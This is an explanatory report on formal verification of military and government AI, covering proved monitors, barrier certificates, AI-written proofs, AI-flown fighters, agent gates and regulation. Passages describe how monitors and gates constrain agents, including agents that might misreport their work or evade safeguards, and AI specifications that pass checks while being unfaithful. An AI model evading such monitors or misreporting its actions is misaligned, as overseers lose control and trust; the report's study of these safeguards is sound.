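Consider an invented network with a machine for the model, a target for it to attack and a server that supplies software packages. The model's machine may contact only the other two. The package server may contact any address, because it has to fetch updates, and it forwards requests. A tester who tries to open an outside connection directly from the model's machine will fail and may conclude that the network is closed. A verifier starts with the model's machine and keeps adding whatever the machines already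 in the set can contact:

- After one step, the set contains the model's machine, the target and the package server.
- After two steps, it also contains the internet, so the property fails, and the verifier can report the path.

If the engineers load the packages in advance and remove the server's outside access, the set stops growing after the first step. This proves the rules allow no path to the internet. For a real network, the verifier works with whole ranges of addresses at once, and the calculation is easy compared with verifying even a small neural network. Amazon offers its cloud customers this kind of check.

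The proof covers only known connections, so it would miss a forgotten wireless card. Engineers must also repeat it whenever a rule changes. With those precautions, the proof would suit a test environment very well, because the specification is a single sentence that the people running the test already rely on.

### Proofs written by AI

The main objection to verifying ordinary software used to be the labor it required. The proof of seL4 took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). That is about 435 lines of C per person-year. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would change this. Language models make things up, but this does little harm when they write proofs, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

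In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random or altered inputs and watch for crashes. The team turned these tests into specifications. Each proof shows that the program survives every possible input, while a fuzz test checks only the inputs it tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V chips. The number of possible inputs under that size limit has more than 150 million digits.

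The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

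Comparing 123 libraries with the 20 person-years spent on one kernel exaggerates the progress, because the proofs establish different properties. seL4's proof shows that the kernel behaves correctly, while most of Claude's show only that a program doesn't crash. A library that misread every benefits claim would still pass if it didn't crash. Claude's proofs also don't cover functions that the fuzz tests never call. Still, attackers often exploit memory errors to break into computers, and few owners of such libraries could have paid for proofs by hand.

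*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs by Google DeepMind's AI agents about the library behind the messaging app Signal. The proven properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. That is much closer to what a military radio needs than the absence of crashes. The proofs apply to the machine code itself, for ARM-type chips, and the compiler can't invalidate proofs about machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-code proof for x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V chips but far more widely deployed. The proof follows a complete Linux program from start to finish.

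HighVoltage is an attempt to verify the code that sets up encrypted WireGuard connections in Linux, and it directly tests how much labour verification takes. Verifying the 1,200 lines would take nearly three person-years at seL4's rate, but Galois hopes to do it in days or weeks. Galois is using Rocq, an established proof assistant, while a second company, Math, Inc., is trying the same task in Lean, a newer one. RAND's AI security centre conceived the project and pays for it. If the attempt fails, the teams will document where the tools or the AI fell short. Galois has so far described the plan but has not reported a result.

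### Who checks what the AI specified?

A proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI tool had to formalise a false step in a calculation, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct number is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the false step became provable. A specification of the drone's radio software could fail in the same way. If it covered only messages whose length is both above and below 64, every program would satisfy it, because no such message exists.

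Such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite one AI agent that wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The computer's checks passed 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another test, researchers asked Claude to describe how a particular database program keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with the program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they stand to gain if experts are needed, but the figures come from other researchers.

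People make these mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a set of 161 specifications that researchers use to test AI on verified programming. They found 80 that were arguably wrong, although the set's creators had accepted every one. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in the specification of a verified cryptographic library and one in a proof. This is Symbolic Software's side of a bitter dispute with the library's maker, which had written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

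Even when the proof about a program is correct, the software the program runs on can also have faults. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified compression program and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime.

Anthropic and Theorem avoided part of the specification problem by starting from existing tests, but this limited them to what those tests check. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results, which catches some differences with little effort. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the proved properties and the trusted parts.

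Somebody still has to read the specification. For the Signal proofs, people guided the agent that wrote the specification, and the proving agents then worked from the approved version without human guidance. About 6.5 million lines of proof depend on some 26,000 lines of specifications and chip descriptions that a reader must trust. At 100 lines an hour, one reviewer could read those in 260 hours, or six or seven working weeks. Reading the proofs at the same speed would take more than 30 years, but nobody needs to because the checker has verified them.

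## Can a proved monitor make an unproved model acceptable?

For some properties, engineers can leave the model unproved and use runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands over control to a simple trusted backup before the machine crosses a safety limit. The unproved controller is often a neural network, and it can be any size because the proof does not cover it.

Engineers have to prove that the monitor's switching rule leaves the network in control only in states from which the backup can still keep the machine safe, whatever the network does before the next check. They must also ensure that the network can't block or alter the monitor, which they can do with an isolating kernel such as seL4.

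The monitor also needs its own source of information. If it uses a recogniser's labels to decide whether someone is standing in the road, the guarantee fails whenever the labels are wrong. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which the monitor instead compared the predicted flight paths under the network's plan and a backup plan, then chose between them. The scenarios included a deliberately defective network, which is the right test because the monitor has to work even when the network performs badly.

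### A supply vehicle at a boundary

Suppose an army's driverless supply vehicle must never cross a certain line, perhaps the edge of a minefield. A neural network drives it, and a limiter caps its speed at 20 metres per second. The monitor reads the vehicle's position and speed, and can intervene only by braking. After the vehicle reaches the switching distance, the brakes can take up to half a second to take effect, and then slow it by 4 metres per second every second.

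During the delay, the vehicle covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres. Braking from speed v at rate a takes v²/(2a) metres, which here is 400/8 = 50, so the monitor must act when 60 metres remain. This holds whatever the network does, since the vehicle can't exceed 20 metres per second and needs less distance to stop at lower speeds.

Now suppose rain halves the braking to 2 metres per second squared. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption about braking no longer holds. The vehicle needs 10 + 400/4 = 110 metres to stop, but the monitor still acts at 60 metres, so the vehicle crosses the line at about 14 metres per second and stops 50 metres past it.

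Engineers could always assume wet ground and have the vehicle brake 110 metres before the line. On a dry day, it would then stop 50 metres short. They could also have the monitor estimate the road's grip, but then the proof would depend on that estimate. An enemy can also attack the assumptions. A false navigation signal that shifts the vehicle's apparent position by 30 metres can make it overrun the line by 30 metres, even if all the software works as proved.

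A fixed distance of 60 metres also puts a depot 40 metres from the line out of reach. The obvious improvement is to let the vehicle come closer at lower speeds. At 10 metres per second, the same calculation gives 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres. This is too little, because the network might accelerate the vehicle during the half-second delay. If the engine can add 3 metres per second every second, the vehicle reaches 11.5 metres per second and needs about 22 metres. A proof would expose this mistake, but a test might miss it if the network didn't accelerate during the delay.

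Even a correct monitor can stop a machine from doing its job. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory on formally verified fallback controllers, including a watchdog to keep test aircraft inside their range. It warns that the fallback and the main controller can interfere with each other and block progress towards the goal. If the monitor kept stopping the vehicle each time its network drove it towards the depot, no supplies would arrive, even though the safety property held throughout.

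### Barrier certificates

For more complicated machines, engineers look for a barrier certificate. This is a function B that gives every state of the machine a number and so marks out a safe set, the states where B is zero or more. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions:

- B is zero or more in every state where the machine may start.
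- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Inside the safe set, B changes at a rate of at least −α(B), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition lets B fall while it is large but not when it reaches zero. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, because B would have to pass through zero for the machine to leave.

For the supply vehicle with its brakes on, B can be d − v²/8, where d is the distance to the line. As the vehicle moves, d shrinks at rate v. On dry ground, v²/8 also shrinks at rate v, so B stays constant. On wet ground, v²/8 shrinks at rate v/2, so B falls even when it is zero, which violates the third condition.

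Nobody can guess such a formula for most machines, so engineers often train a neural network to serve as B and then have to verify that network. Henzinger and colleagues tried this for one satellite approaching another. A full check took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the check had not finished after two hours.

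Their alternative is to check the certificate during operation. At each step, the monitor calculates every state the satellite could reach in the next few seconds, given the limits of its thrusters, and checks only the parts of the certificate that apply to those states. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller. The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, and the satellite receives a new command every 100 milliseconds.

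The guarantee covers only the monitor's lookahead period. For the certificate that timed out, a monitor with a four-second lookahead raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated runs, while one with a 20-second lookahead did so in 164. A warning means the certificate may fail somewhere the satellite could go, not that the satellite would have collided. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that warnings come in time only if every check finishes before the next observation, so an average check time of 16 milliseconds does not by itself show that they will. They concede that a fail-safe may still react too late if the satellite is already close to leaving the safe set.

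### A network with a list of its mistakes

A simpler arrangement is possible when engineers already have the right answer for every input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, start from a table of correct advice for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They train networks to reproduce the table, run them on every entry, and store the entries each network gets wrong in a second, smaller table. In flight, the program looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. The combination agrees with the original table at every entry, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a larger second table.

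The study, from the German Aerospace Center, used two simplified, open-source relatives of the collision-avoidance system that Reluplex was tested on. One advises turns and the other advises climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in the original tables | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
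| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lists of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a purely table-based version would need, which is too much for current flight computers. This comparison overstates the savings, because the 4 GiB is for a much larger system. The safety net returns only the advice for the nearest entry, and a plain list with one byte per entry would do the same. That list would take up about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the safety nets do. More compact storage would shrink the larger safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, making it smaller than the plain list. Christensen and colleagues say their figures are not size estimates for a certified system. The guarantee of correct advice is sound, but nobody has yet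 shown that the method saves memory where memory is limited.

The guarantee also covers only the table entries. The tables for turns contain 41 bearings, about nine degrees apart around the full circle, so a real intruder's bearing nearly always falls between two of them and the software rounds it to the nearest. An earlier version of the idea, which Christensen and colleagues review, used verifiers to prove that a network agrees with the table throughout the box between neighbouring entries, and stored the boxes where the proof failed. This guarantee is stronger, but the developers obtained it only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

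Safety nets can't help the drone's recogniser, because nobody has a table with the right label for every picture.

### The AI-flown fighters

The US Air Force has let AI fly real fighters since late 2022, relying mostly on safeguards older than the AI. Its X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 rebuilt for flight-control experiments. According to The Air Current, a system from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits on the aircraft. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. This is runtime assurance with a human as the final backup. Bill Gray, the Air Force Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test as low risk.

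The arrangement suited the pace of the work, because a proof about the AI would have needed redoing again and again, while the safety trips stayed the same. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. The limits were also needed. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the simulations in which the AI learned to dogfight initially had no rule against overloading the airframe. Engineers added one before the live dogfights.

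In 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet of them. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even 21 flights without a takeover show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 13% of such flights would need one.

None of the published accounts of these AI flights mentions a mathematical proof of any safeguard. The Air Current calls the safety trips "proven", but this presumably means that they have worked in flight.

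A safeguard with a proof flew on the same aircraft in September 2024, but it supervised a human. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor called Guardrails, whose backup is a level turn of 180 degrees. From the aircraft's current state, the monitor calculates what would happen if the turn began now, and takes the smallest margin to any limit along the way as h. The aircraft then receives the command

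(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh),

where β is a positive constant that the engineers choose. If β is 1 and the margin is 3, the backup contributes 5% of the command. At a margin of 0.1 it contributes 90%, and at zero it has full control. The pilot therefore feels a growing resistance instead of a sudden takeover. A theorem guarantees that the aircraft stays within its limits, and for the theorem it hardly matters whether the commands come from a person or a network.

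On five flights with 14 test scenarios, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft never went below the altitude floor or crossed the boundary on the map, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The proof treats the jet as a point mass in still air with a simple delay in its controls, and the real controls are more complicated. This is the wet road again, with a milder outcome. Singletary and colleagues state openly that the guarantee depends on the model, and suggest a larger margin or a better model of the controls. (Singletary runs a company that develops such monitors.)

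*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) comes closest to a proved monitor over an AI pilot. It tested a related monitor in simulation, on a detailed model of the X-62A flown by a neural network.

AI agents took on more tasks in the 2026 flights. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that in April agents used live infrared data to fly 27 intercepts over eight flights. Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, describes a parallel programme that put another supplier's agent on board and tested "enhanced safety protocols" to keep autonomous systems within operator-set limits. In July, DARPA (2026) announced AI-controlled flights of an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control,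 and the jet's core software is unchanged. Neither announcement mentions a formal proof.

In 2024 the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft over the following decade. These aircraft carry no pilot, so their backup has to be automatic, and it has to cope with opponents. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a planned test flight, leaves extra room for a safety pilot to step in. It also requires the system to assure safety only for "reasonable" movements of the aircraft flying ahead, and an enemy pilot has no reason to keep to those.

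### Agents in government systems

A language-model agent acts by sending requests to other programs, for example to open a file or make a payment. Idaho National Laboratory held a workshop in August 2026 on formal methods for national security systems with AI. The workshop's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) suggests that formal methods, which are deterministic, could provide "guaranteed boundaries" for nondeterministic agents. It asks which architectures withstand AI failures but does not propose an answer.

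A boundary of this kind holds even if the agent behaves randomly. Suppose the benefits office lets an agent pay claims, up to a total of £10,000 a day. Every request goes through a small program that keeps a running total, starting each day at zero. The program makes a payment only if the total would stay at or below £10,000, and otherwise passes the request to a caseworker. The total starts within the limit and no step can take it over, so it always stays within the limit. This proof covers every possible sequence of requests, including those from an agent that an attacker controls.

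The engineers still have to get the details right. If the rule limited each payment to £500 but not the total, the agent could make a thousand payments. If two agents share the budget and the gate handles their requests at the same moment, it may check both against a total of £9,800 and approve £150 for each, which brings spending to £10,100. The gate must finish one request before it starts the next. Verifiers for ordinary software are good at finding such faults. The agent must also have no other way to pay, so only the gate should hold the bank password.

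Rules about the order of actions work in the same way. The gate can stop the agent from rejecting a claim until a caseworker has approved the rejection, or from sending any message to an outside address once it has opened a classified file. The second rule also blocks harmless messages, but it is provable, whereas the rule "no message reveals anything classified" would require a program that recognises every paraphrase.

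No rule of this kind can establish that a permitted action is wise. An agent can stay within its budget and still pay £400 to the wrong applicant. To prevent that, the gate would have to determine who should receive the money, and an office with such a gate wouldn't need the agent.

Truthfulness is only slightly easier, because the gate can check the agent's reports only against its own records, and a caseworker mostly needs to know about things outside them. If the agent reports that it paid 14 claims, the gate can compare the number with its log. If the agent reports that it checked an applicant's bank statements, the log can show that it opened them, but not that it understood them or mentioned a suspicious transfer.

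The office can reduce the damage by making actions reversible. If the gate holds every payment for 24 hours, a caseworker who notices a mistake can cancel the payment before it goes out. The delay works somewhat like the vehicle's brakes, but it depends on someone noticing in time, and an applicant who urgently needs the money waits a day longer.

### When there is nothing safe to switch to

The supply vehicle can stop, but some military systems have no equivalent action. No switching rule can be proved for those systems, because the backup is not safe in any state.

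Suppose a ship's radar detects an unknown aircraft 10 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres per second, a speed that fits either an airliner or a cruise missile. The aircraft will arrive in 40 seconds, and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, so the crew must fire within 25 seconds. If they need 35 seconds to identify the aircraft, the monitor has no safe fallback, because holding fire may lose the ship and firing may shoot down an airliner.

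A better sensor could restore a safe backup. If another radar detects the aircraft at 15 kilometres, the crew has 60 seconds, including 45 to decide. A monitor can then hold fire until the identification is complete, and engineers can prove that enough time remains. The proof assumes that the crew identifies the aircraft correctly and that no missile flies faster than expected. A missile at 500 metres per second would leave only 15 seconds for the decision, and holding fire would no longer be a safe backup.

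Developers can still prove that the software follows narrower rules, such as never firing into a civil air corridor. But an enemy who learns of this rule can send missiles down the corridor. The rule protects airliners but puts the ship at greater risk, and a proof can't show whether that is the right choice.

The monitor can also hand control to the older system that the AI replaced. Engineers can prove that the handover happens within a second of a specified fault. The older system may still miss the missile, so the handover bounds the harm only if the navy knows from tests and experience how well that system performs.

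Advice on targets usually allows more time. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, the software can withhold its recommendation and leave the work to analysts. This backup is safe for the people in the building, though perhaps not for soldiers whom the target threatens. Deciding when to use it is harder. A monitor can check the age of an image or a list of protected sites, but it cannot independently check whether the building is a barracks. If it relies on the model's confidence, it will accept wrong answers that have high confidence.

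## Do any military or government rules require such proof?

As of late 2026, none of the main rules for military and government AI requires a formal proof before a system is used. Officials have to collect test results, reviews and signatures, and they can mostly choose the methods. A supplier could offer a proof as evidence under nearly all of these rules, but would usually still have to run every test. The main exception is civil aviation, where proofs about ordinary software can replace some tests.

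### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's central rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies in full to weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Developers must plan how to show that such a weapon is reliable under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures. The evidence must be stronger when an unintended attack could do more harm.

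Each weapon needs senior approval twice, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review because of an "urgent military need".

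The original 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* already called for "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation", but a programme can meet that requirement with reviews and tests, without formal proof. The department's February 2025 testing guidebook recommends formal methods as a complement to physical testing, but it isn't binding on programme managers.

Many weapons that use AI never undergo the senior review. A drone whose operator confirms each target, for example, counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need it. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no programme had met the criteria, or those that did had received waivers.

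In NSPM-11, a memorandum of June 2026, the president ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is not publicly clear whether he met the deadline, so the requirements above come from the 2023 text.

### What Congress enacted for 2026

Congress sets much of the Pentagon's policy through an annual defence authorisation act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) covers the current act, and none of the AI provisions it summarises requires a formal proof. Congress has come closest to addressing the subject through a Senate committee's direction on formal methods, which led to a strategy but not to a requirement that systems must meet before fielding.

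Section 1533 matters most for evidence. It requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write, by June 2027, a standard framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and validation methods. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Congress set no performance thresholds, so the team could include formal proof among the methods.

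A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year within the department. This threshold tends to capture general-purpose assistants, whose models are far too large for most proofs. A small network that advises 200 pilots on avoiding collisions would fall below it, although a verifier might well prove something useful about that network. Basumallik and colleagues object to the threshold because some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, may have very few users.

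Other sections deal with evidence more narrowly:

- Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI contractors, covering threats such as poisoned training data. The department must weigh the benefits against the cost of slowing AI development.
- Section 1507 forbids the defence secretary to abolish certain red teams that support operational tests, unless he first gives Congress a specified certification.
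- Section 6603 requires testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies. The standards must cover nine qualities, including fairness, appropriateness and trustworthiness, and hardly any of the nine has a mathematical definition that a verifier could use.

Congress also requires the Pentagon, under section 1061, to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving its own review under Directive 3000.09. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, each notice must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration of the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues point out a gap in this rule, which does not require the department to report that it has extended a waiver beyond that duration.

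### The bill for 2027

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the next act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The House Armed Services Committee released a final text on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). That text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and none of the headings in its research and testing title mentions formal methods. The earlier versions show what the House and the Senate committee each wanted, though the final text may differ from both.

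In May, a House Armed Services subcommittee drafted its part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The draft would create a framework for deploying new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It would also give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies, with testing in proportion to the mission's risk. The revised policies would have to cover both weapons and software that recommends targets, such as Maven. They would also need procedures for "rapidly fielding" a system after a material change to its model or data.

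The Senate committee wanted a more detailed law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's text as largely following a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would write the existing review into law, with some changes, and set criteria for testing.

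The Coons-Reed bill uses "verification" to mean an official's check that a system meets a list of conditions. The under secretary for research and engineering would make this check before prototyping and again before fielding. Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". A recogniser retrained during those three years could therefore keep its official verification even if its proof no longer applied.

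Several of the bill's conditions would nevertheless suit formal verification:

- Operators must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Engineers could prove that the drone's control software obeys a stop command in every state, whatever the recogniser reports.
- Testers must use the "best means and methods available to the Department" to check that software changes haven't degraded critical safety features. For a small safety monitor, a supplier could reasonably argue that the best method is a proof.
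- Changes to the "state transition matrix", a table of the system's modes and the permitted moves between them, can trigger a new test of the whole system. Model checkers are designed to explore such tables exhaustively.

Testers would also have to confirm that engineers can quickly retrain a system on new data to correct unintended behaviour, a condition that makes proof harder.

The bill also has large exemptions. It would not apply to systems that intercept time-critical attacks under an operator's supervision, if their targets are objects such as missiles. People who want proof mainly give the example of an air-defence system with seconds to stop a missile, which would be exempt from the review if an operator supervised it. The defence secretary could also exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if he found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence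 committee objected within 30 days. A proof about the weapon's software could not settle that comparison, because it depends on how well human supervisors perform.

The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would be responsible for most of the testing. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, so the office might struggle to review the tests it already receives, let alone proofs.

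### Suppliers and AI-written code

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill covering companies that sell frontier AI to the Pentagon and have AI contracts worth at least $100 million. The department would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Vincent reports that these companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards. They would have 72 hours to report incidents such as stolen weights, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities.

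At least every 90 days, each company would also certify that its information was still accurate and complete. The certificate is a signed statement about the company's disclosures, not a mathematical proof about its models. The Pentagon could still learn from it about faults that nobody had thought to specify.

The Pentagon's instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", by contrast, has been in force since 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction treats AI-written code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. The code must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand, and developers remain fully accountable for it. They must also record which models and versions they used, as part of the evidence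 that accompanies the software.

This is a sensible default for code without any guarantee, but Harper describes no lighter procedure for code with a machine-checked proof. If an AI agent wrote the drone's radio software and proved that it never reads outside its memory, a person would still have to search the code for such faults. Reviewing the specification would probably be a better use of that person's time.

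### Civilian agencies

The benefits office would come under memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued in April 2025. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in civilian agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A model whose scores largely determine who loses a benefit would qualify.

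Before using such a model, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use and assess its likely impact in writing. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the model, train the staff who use it and give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal. The agency's own chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements in writing if following them would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

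The memorandum doesn't mention formal proof. A proof that two claims differing only in the applicant's sex always get the same score would still be strong evidence in the impact assessment. Agencies often can't obtain such a proof because the supplier keeps the weights secret. In that case, OMB lets the agency test the model by sending queries and examining the answers. The memorandum excludes national security systems.

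### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. It makes senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires teams to verify, validate and test a system throughout its life. Riskier uses need approval at a more senior level. The directive does not require formal proof.

The UK Ministry of Defence once required such proof for ordinary software. In 1991 its interim standard 00-55 required suppliers of safety-critical software to write a formal specification and prove that the software met it. In the 2000s the ministry moved to a standard under which suppliers argue that a system is safe and choose their own evidence.

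The Common Criteria, an international scheme that governments use to assess security products, still requires proof at the highest of its seven levels. A product at that level must have a formal model of its security policy and a formally verified design. A few data diodes have reached it. The levels cover security functions, not the accuracy of a learned component, so they would be no use for judging a recogniser.

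NATO has principles instead of detailed rules. Its revised AI strategy of 2024 reaffirms six of them, including reliability and traceability. Lawfare reports that the strategy also aims to hold all AI systems to a "verifiable framework" of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The strategy doesn't demand mathematical proofs, so "verifiable" presumably means that others can check the process. NATO's members still have to write such principles into their own rules and contracts.

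The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. A recogniser built only for an army's drones falls outside the act, but the exemption doesn't cover a civilian police force's use of the same recogniser. For high-risk civilian uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, the act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't require suppliers to prove either mathematically.

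### What civil aviation asks for

Civil aviation has gone furthest in defining what evidence a learned component needs. A supplement to the industry standard DO-178C lets proofs replace some tests of ordinary flight software. But the standard relies on engineers being able to trace each piece of code to a requirement, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published concept papers on "learning assurance", evidence that the training process produced what the requirements call for. The papers cover AI that assists people and AI that collaborates with them. They are guidance for now, but EASA is turning them into formal specifications. Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, are also drafting a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

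Both use a W-shaped process, which de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart describe in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down one side from requirements to code and up the other as they check each stage. The W joins two Vs. In the first, engineers define the requirements and operating conditions, collect data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they convert the model into software and hardware for the aircraft and verify it again, because rounding or compilation may have changed the verified network.

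The three engineers, who work for Airbus's defence division, apply the first V to a hypothetical network that finds fighters approaching a tanker aircraft to refuel. The network must work under clear and cloudy skies, so the engineers define four lighting conditions, sunny or cloudy in the morning or afternoon, and require each to account for a quarter of the images in most of the datasets. The network must also work when the refuelling boom hides part of the fighter. To meet the accuracy requirement, it must reach a minimum average score on a set of test images.

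A tester can check all of these requirements, but "every cloudy sky" is as hard to define for a verifier as "ambulance". The example's closest attempt at a definition is to classify lighting by the image's average brightness, which is precise enough for a verifier but would also count a bright picture of a hangar as "sunny".

Formal methods can still supply part of the evidence. EASA's project with Collins Aerospace examined which learning-assurance objectives such methods could help meet. The proofs about sensor errors are well suited to this, since stability is one of the qualities EASA wants manufacturers to demonstrate. An aircraft maker may also propose its own way of meeting an objective, but the authority has to accept it before certifying the aircraft.

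The first version of the draft standard will cover only offline supervised learning, in which engineers train a network on labelled examples and then freeze it before installation. It would not cover the AI pilots that learned to dogfight by trial and error in simulation.

### How military aircraft borrow civil rules

EASA can't approve a fighter, because European law excludes military and other state aircraft from its remit. The Chicago Convention of 1944, an international treaty, likewise governs civil aircraft and leaves state aircraft to their governments. Each European country therefore decides whether its military aircraft are fit to fly.

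Separate national rules are expensive when several countries buy the same aircraft, so the European Defence Agency runs a forum where military authorities agree on common requirements. It also maintains a set of certification criteria and lists the military and civil standards that address each criterion. When a country buys a new aircraft, its authority can use these criteria to assemble the rules the maker must meet, which can include EASA's. Civil rules on learning assurance, and any proofs accepted under them, could therefore be used for military aircraft without a new law.

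De Cacqueray and colleagues doubt that the civil rules will be enough. Military authorities may need their own standards for mission success and robustness in combat, neither of which an airliner has to demonstrate. Safety rules can also understate how much a failure matters to an air force. In the refuelling example, the network needs only the second-lowest of five levels of development rigour because its failure would have at most a minor effect on safety, even though a failure that left a fighter without fuel could ruin its mission.

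### An unofficial guideline

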